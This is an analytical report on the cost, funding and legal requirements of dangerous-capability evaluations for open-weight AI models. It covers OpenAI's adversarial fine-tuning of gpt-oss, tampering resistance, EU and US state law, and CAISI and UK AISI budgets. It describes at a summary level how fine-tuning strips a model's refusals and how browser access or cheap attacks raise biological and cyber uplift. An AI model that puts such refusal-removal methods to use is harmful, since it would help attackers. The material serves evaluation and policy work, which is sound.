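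The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would also be below "High".

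In biology, the fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, which OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though on most of OpenAI's tests another open model already came close to gpt-oss without the extra training.

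The extra training made no clear difference to cyberattack ability. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. Every model, including o3, failed all five simulated networks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

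Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser. An evaluator with little money should probably start with those two steps and leave more intensive training until later. This rule is less reliable for cyber tests of current models, because a model that already succeeds occasionally may gain more from intensive training. In 2025 gpt-oss could not finish even an easy cyber range, but in July 2026 Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

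Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, which may have made the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was.

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio's involvement gives the biology results some outside support. The researchers also warn against comparing each release only with the models already available, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous one.

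### Better tools and modified copies

Better tools can make a model dangerous in a subject it knows little about. Some developers filter hazardous biology out of the training data, which is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. But Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when it had a relevant textbook or paper in front of it. An evaluator who tests such a model without web access may therefore underestimate how dangerous it is.

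Retrying can also make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their cyber version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They think that many attempts would be feasible for an attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Evaluators also need to check how tokens are counted before comparing results from different scaffolds. CAISI's limit on some agent tasks is 1 million tokens and UK AISI's is 50 million, but CAISI weights tokens by type. Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. If 95% of the tokens are repeated input, 4% are new input and 1% are output, CAISI's limit allows about 26 million unweighted tokens.

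After a model's release, other people make far too many modified versions to test individually, so evaluators have to choose. The strongest candidates for testing are popular copies of the most capable models, especially if someone has removed the refusals or trained the copy in a dangerous subject. A compressed copy that runs on much cheaper hardware may also be worth testing, because more people can use it.

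### What Concordia AI and Z.ai ask of developers

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 would make developers responsible for much of this work. During planning, developers should estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow with model size. Before release, they should simulate tampering and measure what the modified model can do in the most dangerous subjects. Auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning necessary for an open-weight release.

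Developers should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models to see how much risk the release would add. They should repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training, architecture, tools or form of release.

The results place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, provided the risk would stay acceptable even if someone removed its refusals or trained it for harm. The developer should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, and hold back a red model until re-evaluating it. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then opened access more widely, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

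The framework's advice on how much testing to do is less convincing. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed ones, and simplified evaluation for models well below them. Yet Kimi K3 was well below them when it completed The Last Ones. Tse and colleagues themselves argue elsewhere in the framework that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

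### Measurement problems without a solution

The framework does not specify how much fine-tuning is enough, and researchers have not settled the question. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list worst-case testing before release among the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported such testing before release, and they explain why the testing is difficult.

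One reason is that there is no standard test. Two sets of tools can measure a model's abilities under several kinds of tampering, but neither covers the full range, and small changes in the training settings can alter the results. Researchers also measure an attacker's effort in different ways, such as training steps, tokens or computing time. Two evaluators can therefore both report that a model resisted tampering even though one tried much harder.

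Most research on resistance to tampering has focused on fine-tuning. People can also merge a model with another, compress it, remove parts of it or edit its parameters directly, and it is unclear which of these an evaluator needs to try. Testing every combination would cost too much, since even ordinary fine-tuning can vary in data, length and settings. If researchers could show which attacks are redundant, evaluators could skip them and save money.

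Casper and colleagues also see no practical way yet to test the thousands of modified models already in circulation. Fine-tuning each one as part of the test would make this even harder.

These problems make it risky to treat a worst-case test as an upper limit. Simulated tampering is better understood as giving a higher lower bound than ordinary testing, rather than the tighter upper bound that Tse and colleagues describe, because an attacker with better data or more time might get further than the evaluator did. Resistance to a small amount of fine-tuning is not very reassuring either. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of training steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It would cost more on a model as large as Kimi K3, but an attacker with a million-dollar budget could easily afford it.

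### What open weights save

Open weights also save evaluators time and money, partly because evaluators don't have to arrange special access. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, it tested the closed models with their service-level safeguards switched off, unlike the public versions. An evaluator without that access may have to negotiate for it or accept lower scores caused by the safeguards.

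Researchers can also examine an open-weight model's internals and repeat each other's tests on the same weights, even years later. Evaluators can publish their setup and results so that others do not have to start again.

Sharing would save the most on worst-case fine-tuning, but it is harder there because a copy trained to be as dangerous as possible should not be posted publicly. OpenAI did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss. Other evaluators have to repeat the training or find a secure way to share the copy.

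Hosting companies' low prices help mainly with tests of the released model. A company that hosts that model may not host an evaluator's modified copy, in which case the evaluator has to rent hardware. Renting eight B300 GPUs for a week costs about as much as 300 cyber-range attempts with GLM-5.2 through a hosting company.

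## Finding who has a reason or a duty to pay

A published evaluation of an open-weight model is a public good because it benefits people who did not pay for it, and one reader's use of the results takes nothing away from other readers. This makes it hard to find someone to pay for the evaluation, even when it is worth far more than it costs.

Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and is worth $100,000 to each of thirty parties. Its total value is $3 million, so it is worth doing, but a party that paid for it alone would lose $900,000. If all thirty split the bill, each would pay $33,333 and gain $66,667. But each would do better by refusing, because it would gain the full $100,000 while the other twenty-nine paid $34,483 each. If more than twenty refuse, each remaining party has to pay more than the evaluation is worth to it, so the evaluation probably won't happen.

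The problem is smaller for cheap tests. Any one of the thirty would benefit enough from the modest cyber evaluation priced earlier, at $58,000 to $92,000, to justify paying for it alone. That would not be true of worst-case fine-tuning with a large computing budget, or of most uplift studies.

A single party with a big enough stake can also solve the problem. If the evaluation were worth $1.5 million to one of the thirty, that party would gain by paying the whole cost itself. An evaluator could instead keep the results private and sell them, but then anyone who did not buy them would get no warning.

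### Why a closed developer has more reason to test

The developer has the model before anyone else and is the only party that can still change it or hold it back. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. Evidence that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon might delay the release and send customers to a competitor, and it would show that the developer knew of the danger. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. While the law remains unclear, the developer takes less risk by not finding out what its model can do.

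Open developers also collect less of the money their models earn. If customers spend $100 million a year running a model, a closed developer that hosts all the use receives the whole sum, and a $1 million evaluation takes 1% of it. An open developer that hosts a fifth of the use receives $20 million, so the same evaluation takes 5%. Licence fees from other hosts, such as those Moonshot asks some businesses to negotiate, can narrow the difference.

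A closed developer can also act on what it learns after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An open developer can publish a corrected model, but it only helps people who install it. For an open developer, testing is therefore mostly useful for deciding whether to release the weights.

Some developers of open-weight models test them anyway. OpenAI had a large closed business and a reputation to protect when it tested gpt-oss, and Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before it published GLM-5.3's weights. A developer that wants to sell to governments and large companies has a similar reason to test. This motive is weakest for tests that the developer expects its model to fail.

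### Companies that host, use or insure

Hosting companies earn money from every request and can see how customers use the model. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to hosts and the platforms that distribute weights, because the developer no longer controls access. But several companies usually sell access to the same weights. A host that spent $1 million on an evaluation could not easily charge more than a competitor that read the published results for free.

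A host has a better reason to test its own service, for example to find out whether compression has made the model worse or whether its filters stop harmful requests. It gains little from knowing what somebody could do with the weights on a private machine.

Large users can save a lot by switching to open-weight models. The company Lindy cut its inference costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on Chinese models in Europe. At that rate, a company spending $2 million a year would save $1.9 million, enough to pay for the $1 million evaluation in the example.

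The company would probably buy a different test, though. It needs to know whether the model does the work, leaks data or obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document. Its operations don't depend on whether a stranger could use another copy to design a pathogen. Regulators already doubt that companies look hard enough at the risks to themselves, and *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) describes worries that companies are taking on significant risk without realising it.

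Some companies may not know which model they are using. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track. A company that doesn't know its software contains such a model has no reason to pay for an evaluation of that model.

Insurers could have a much larger stake. An insurer that expects to pay $1 billion a year in claims for cyberattacks would recover the cost of a $1 million evaluation if the findings helped its customers prevent 0.1% of those losses. But it could instead raise its premiums or stop covering attacks that involve AI, which would be simpler than testing models. A cyber insurer would also have little reason to pay for biology tests, because its policies would not cover most of the harm from a pandemic.

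### Governments, rivals and foundations

A government comes closest to having a reason to pay for the whole evaluation. If all thirty parties in the example are in one country, their government gets $3 million of benefit from spending $1 million. It may also have the secret knowledge about weapons needed for a good test, and it can warn hospitals or power companies about what it finds. But open-weight models cross borders, so each government can also wait for another to publish results.

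Rivalry can lead a government to pay for evaluations sooner. The House Homeland Security Committee calls China's spread of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. These concerns give the United States a reason beyond public safety to pay for tests of Chinese models.

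Competing developers have a commercial version of the same motive. A company that sells a closed model has the staff and test tasks to evaluate an open-weight model, and it gains if customers think a free competitor is dangerous. It has less reason to publish a result showing that the competitor is safe and nearly as good.

Rivals can fund useful tests, but they choose which models to test and which results to emphasise. An American government that worries about Chinese influence may give less attention to Amazon's Ergo. Open weights at least let other evaluators repeat a test, so a rival's finding deserves more trust if the rival has published its setup.

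Foundations are well suited to paying for public goods because they have no model to sell and can consider the benefits to everyone. But they have no duty to pay, and they have to weigh an evaluation against everything else they could fund.

### What a test after release can still do

Testing a model after its weights are released, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, can still affect what other people do next, even though nobody can take the weights back.

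Defenders can act on a warning even if the model is already public. When Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, software makers gained a reason to deliver fixes to users faster. A worrying result in biology could lead companies that make DNA to screen their orders more carefully. These measures also protect people against later models with the same ability.

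Hosting companies can add filters or stop serving the model, and users can pick another one. Platforms can take down modified copies that have become especially dangerous. Anyone who already has a copy keeps it, but an unskilled person who starts looking later may have more trouble finding one.

Evaluation results can also inform a developer's next release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, so a problem that evaluators found in GLM-5.2 could have affected plans for GLM-5.3.

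A test before release can be worth much more than one after, because the developer can still keep the weights private, retrain the model without hazardous material, or give defenders access to it first. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm that a good test would reveal, so the expected harm is $10 million. A test before release could prevent all of it if the developer acted on the result. A test after release that let defenders prevent a fifth of the harm would be worth $2 million, still twice the cost of a $1 million evaluation. The later test may be the better purchase if the developer intends to release the model whatever the result.

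### What EU law requires

Where nobody has a strong enough reason to pay, a law can make the developer pay. The main laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and New York differ in whether they require any testing.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the main duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
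| Minimum annual revenue for the main duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Must the developer test for severe risks? | Yes | Only as its own published framework provides | Only as its own published framework provides |
| Start date | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model as a download counts as placing it on the market, so a developer cannot avoid the Act by giving its weights away.

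Article 53 of the Act excuses open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission adds that developers must not charge for the model under the licence, so Kimi K3's special terms for some businesses might disqualify it.

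The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Any later reinforcement learning would add to the total.

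*Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer therefore has the duty to test and bears the initial cost. The article sets no token budget or number of attempts and does not mention fine-tuning.

Developers that trail the leaders may be able to avoid the duty to evaluate. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the compute threshold, but it can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the duty no longer applies. An open-weight developer that is several months behind might well make this argument, even though a model that far behind can still be dangerous.

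People who modify a model seldom take on any duty of their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as providers only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning uses far less than that. The original developer's evaluation may therefore be the only one the Act requires for the model and all its modified copies.

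### How the EU can enforce the duty

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. Skipping an evaluation to save €1 million would lose such a company money on average if its chance of having to pay the maximum fine were more than about 7%.

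Under *Article 92*, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to weights and hosting infrastructure and specify how fast that access must run. The provider could therefore have to pay some of the computing cost. The Commission could download an open-weight model's weights, but it might still need the developer's source code or the exact setup of the developer's own service.

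The Commission has begun to use its new powers. On 24 August, its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those covered by Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

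European rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. A company with no office or assets in Europe may doubt that it would ever have to pay a fine. The threat is stronger for companies that want European customers, because they could lose access to the market. Alibaba, for example, has a deal to put its Qwen models into Siemens software, and would lose sales if it were shut out.

The Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). If the case is urgent and there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. For open weights, acting before release is much more effective than acting after, because a recall could stop companies from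 selling access in Europe but would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Huxiu points out that the main Chinese developers were not among the roughly 190 organisations that signed an EU code on labelling AI-generated content. That code is voluntary and does not cover dangerous-capability evaluation, so their absence is poor evidence about whether they will comply with Article 55.

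### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

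When such a developer releases a model, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Publishing weights counts as a release, because the law covers making a model available for others to copy or modify.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but does not specify which tests to run or how thorough they must be. A company that promises worst-case fine-tuning in its framework would break the law by skipping it, but one that promises very little would have few testing commitments to follow. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

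New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework and the same summaries of risk assessments but prescribes no tests. An early version would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final law does make large developers help pay for the state office that oversees them.

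Both state laws could miss many open-weight models. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as it would need to reach the EU threshold. California's legislators foresaw part of this problem and wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

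### How much evaluation a regulator may demand

Even the EU cannot demand unlimited testing. Its law requires every measure to be proportionate, and Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, apply this principle to AI evaluations. A regulator would have to ask three questions about each test:

1. Is it suitable? The test has to provide meaningful information about the risk in question.
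2. Is it necessary? No less burdensome test may be equally effective.
3. Is it balanced? The burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* (2026) plots the effectiveness of different evaluations against their burden. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive is a co-author, says the burden includes computing, development work and disruption to the AI company's systems or release plans. The least burdensome tests at each level of effectiveness form what economists call a Pareto frontier. A test that is more burdensome than another but no more effective lies off the frontier, so a regulator should not require it.

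UK AISI's cyber tests show how the second question could apply. The Commission would not need 50 million tokens per attempt to learn which closed models an open-weight model resembles, because UK AISI got the same answer with 2.5 million. It could need the larger budget to find the hardest attack the model can carry out, since the smaller one is less effective for that purpose. A full set of short tasks costs a few thousand dollars, which is easy to justify for a model near the frontier.

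Intensive fine-tuning is harder to justify. Given the gpt-oss results in biology, a regulator that demanded a $1 million training run would need reason to think it would reveal more than removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser would.

Under the third question, a regulator compares the burden on the developer with the benefit to society, and can therefore correct the public-good problem. The $1 million evaluation from the start of this section would pass because its total benefit is $3 million, even though the developer might gain only $100,000 from it.

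That benefit is hard to quantify. Mougán and colleagues say that regulators lack a method for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, and so have to rely more on value judgements. Regulators have some discretion to do this in complex cases. The size of the developer will complicate those judgements, because a $1 million test would be a negligible expense for Amazon but could be a serious one for a start-up whose model is just as dangerous.

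## What governments pay for

Governments can pay for evaluations themselves instead of ordering developers to run them. CAISI and UK AISI have each tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI has up to $10 million a year and UK AISI has roughly eight times as much, but these budgets also have to cover testing closed models, building new tests and other work.

In the American budget process, a request is what the administration asks Congress for, an authorisation is a law that allows Congress to provide money later, and an appropriation provides the money. Officials and politicians have proposed up to $100 million a year for CAISI, but only the smallest figure in the table is an appropriation.

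| Figure for CAISI | Amount per year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Law, extended by a stopgap to 11 December |
| Fiscal 2027 House committee bill | Up to $15 million, including grants for chip security | Not law |
| Authorisation for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Proposal to Congress |
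| Amendment to the authorisation | $100 million | Withdrawn |

### The money CAISI has

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the budget documents use the old name.

On 23 January, nearly four months into fiscal 2026, President Trump signed the act that funds NIST for that year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The statement that accompanies the act gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST can spend up to $10 million of this on CAISI, and the rest pays for its other AI work.

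NIST does not always spend its AI money in the year it receives it. Congress appropriated $51.0 million for the agency's whole AI programme in fiscal 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. For fiscal 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, presumably using what was left over. A larger appropriation may therefore take a year or more to produce more tests, especially if CAISI has to hire people first.

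### The request for 2027

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than half in fiscal 2027, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Most of the cut would come from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added. The administration wanted more money for only one NIST programme, AI, and all of the increase would go to CAISI.

NIST puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million, above the $10 million in the 2026 statement. The request would add $16 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives the new total as $28 million. It appears to count the AI programme's whole $17 million increase, from $56 million to $73 million, which includes about $1 million for inflation.

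NIST would spend $11 million of the extra $16 million on rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It would create 34 posts, including two for senior specialists in cyberattack. Because new hires would start during the year, NIST budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in 2027. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, or about $203,000 each.

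The two cyber specialists would earn $143,913 and $169,279. With benefits at the average rate for the new posts, they would cost about $95 and $111 an hour, less than Bowley's $125 to $190 for consultants. But CAISI has to compete with AI companies and security firms to recruit them.

The remaining $11 million would go to contractors, equipment and other expenses, including $3.0 million for outside research contracts and $1.8 million for equipment. Renting the eight-chip B300 machine, which is barely large enough to hold Kimi K3, would cost about $760,000 a year at the late-November price. CAISI could afford that even on its present budget, though it would use almost 8% of the total.

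With the extra money, NIST's target is for CAISI to publish eight reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve a year from 2029. Without it, the target is four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. The increase would more than double the budget and double the number of reports in 2027. That works out to $4 million per additional report, but this is not the price of a test, because the money would also pay for work that never appears in a public report.

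The same request would cut funding for NIST's biotechnology programme by 35% and for its cybersecurity and privacy programme by 5%. CAISI has to judge threats in both fields, and it may have less expertise and equipment to draw on elsewhere in the agency.

### What Congress has offered

In April, before the House committee settled its bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked the House's appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI, without naming an amount. The other signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the testing group FAR.AI and the software company Workday.

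The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) would give CAISI up to $15 million, about half of what the administration wanted. That money would also have to pay for a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. If the grants used $5 million, CAISI would be left with the $10 million it has now.

The committee would also require NIST to consult companies and researchers about the security of open-source AI and publish voluntary guidance within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The committee mentions malicious modification of models, compromised supply chains and data leaks. The guidance could help companies use open-weight models safely, but the instruction does not require NIST to test whether any particular model could help with an attack or a biological weapon.

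By June the full House had passed only two of its twelve spending bills and had not passed the one that funds NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations More Delays Expected*. The total was still two later in the summer, according to American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*.

The Senate committee's report, released on 12 November (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*), proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the administration's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists artificial intelligence among the fields this money would support but gives no figure for CAISI.

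In the meantime CAISI runs on stopgap funding. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) describes the August draft, which would continue existing funding until 11 December. As of 19 November, the stopgap in force was due to expire on that date and Congress had still not settled the 2027 amounts, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. At $10 million a year, funding from 1 October to 11 December comes to about $2 million. An evaluator with such short-term funding can buy tokens and rent chips, but it is poorly placed to hire 34 people or start a cyber range that takes five months to build.

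### The bill to put CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename, move or close it more easily than it could a body created by Congress. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the administration later chose a different name.

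The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less.

Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for the work the bill would give CAISI. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but wanted to agree on it later. Obernolte also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The cap matters because even a well-funded evaluator would have to rely on contractors if it had too few specialists.

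Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have drafted a framework that would combine the bill with safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws could attract support from companies that dislike them, but it could also lose the bill votes from people who want both CAISI and the state laws. In February, two Republicans and two Democrats in the U.S. Senate introduced *S. 3952* (2026), a bill on AI standards.

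The House committee also voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish the National AI Research Resource in law. The programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students shared access to computing, data and tools. University evaluators could use it to run open-weight models too large for their own machines, but they would probably have to compete for computing time with other AI researchers.

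### Britain and the European Union

Britain has planned further ahead: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). In October 2025 the department published these plans as a guide, because it may move money between years or withdraw it from work that is not delivering results.

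The reduction from £66 million to £60 million is about 9%, and the later figures do not rise with inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT says the money is enough to maintain current operations. But the cost of testing the newest models is rising, and two models have already solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range at the first attempt. The same operations may therefore cover a smaller share of what needs testing.

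UK AISI can also use publicly funded supercomputers. This helps most with open-weight models, which the institute can run itself, but it does little to reduce the cost of specialists' time.

The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. This implies about $80 million for UK AISI, consistent with £60 million at $1.33 to the pound. The difference in funding security is as important as the difference in size. UK AISI has a plan that runs to 2030, while CAISI's funding runs to 11 December.

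The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit this summer, about as many as NIST wants to add to CAISI. If each cost as much as one of NIST's new employees, their pay and benefits would total about $7.3 million a year. Because the office is also a regulator, the unit's staff also have to judge whether many companies comply with the law, which leaves less time for running evaluations.

### How much is left for open-weight models

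None of these budgets has a separate line for open-weight models. Under NIST's request, CAISI has to use its money to test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse leading Chinese models and their weaknesses, and follow the progress of AI in the United States and abroad. It also does research and develops methods that other organisations can use. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before release, and these are mostly closed.

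Testing open-weight models might take between 8% and 34% of the budget. The low estimate assumes that 40% of the budget pays for testing and that a fifth of the testing is of open-weight models, because closed American models come first. The high estimate takes the testing share from NIST's request, where $11 million of the extra $16 million is for rapid testing. It assumes that half of the testing is of open-weight models, because the Chinese models that CAISI has to analyse mostly have public weights.

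| Budget | Low estimate (8%) | High estimate (34%) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now, $10 million | $0.8 million | $3.4 million |
| House committee, $15 million before chip grants | $1.2 million | $5.2 million |
| NIST's request, $27 million | $2.2 million | $9.3 million |
| UK AISI, about $80 million | $6.4 million | $27.5 million |

The two percentages are assumptions, and they may fit UK AISI less well than CAISI because they come partly from an American document. The table is still useful for judging what kind of evaluation each body could afford.

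Z.ai, Moonshot and Amazon released at least five strong open-weight models between June and early December 2026: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. At that pace, an evaluator would have to test about ten a year. CAISI would have $80,000 for each on the low estimate and $340,000 on the high one. A modest cyber evaluation on rented hardware costs $98,000 to $119,000, so CAISI could run one on most or all of the ten models. It could not also give each model a biology evaluation with human participants and the fine-tuning that an attacker with $1 million could afford.

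UK AISI would have between $640,000 and $2.75 million for each of ten models a year. It could therefore pay for a $1 million evaluation of several of them, and perhaps of all ten.

CAISI and UK AISI can save money by dividing the work, as they partly did with Kimi K3. If CAISI ran the cyber tests on a new model and UK AISI ran the biology tests, neither would have to pay for both. The saving depends on each sharing its results with the other, and the public benefits only if at least one publishes its results.

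These estimates also suggest that money alone does not explain why CAISI publishes so little. At NIST's target of four reports a year, CAISI's budget comes to $2.75 million per report, many times the cost of a modest evaluation. Some of the difference funds other work, and some funds testing whose results the government does not publish.

### Whether the public sees the results

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. CAISI had not resumed publishing them by early November.

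The government can still act on an unpublished evaluation, but hosting companies, users and software makers learn nothing from it, and other evaluators may pay to repeat it.

NIST sets targets for the number of published reports. The lower target, which assumes no new funding, is four in fiscal 2027, and CAISI will miss even that unless it starts publishing again.

Under the budget request, NIST would also follow new government-wide guidance against using federal money to publish research results unless a statute requires the publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. The aim is to stop paying fees to academic journals, so the guidance may not affect reports that CAISI puts on its own website. But it could make publishing methods in journals, where other scientists would review them, harder for CAISI's staff.

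### Who CAISI answers to

A new director of CAISI started in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

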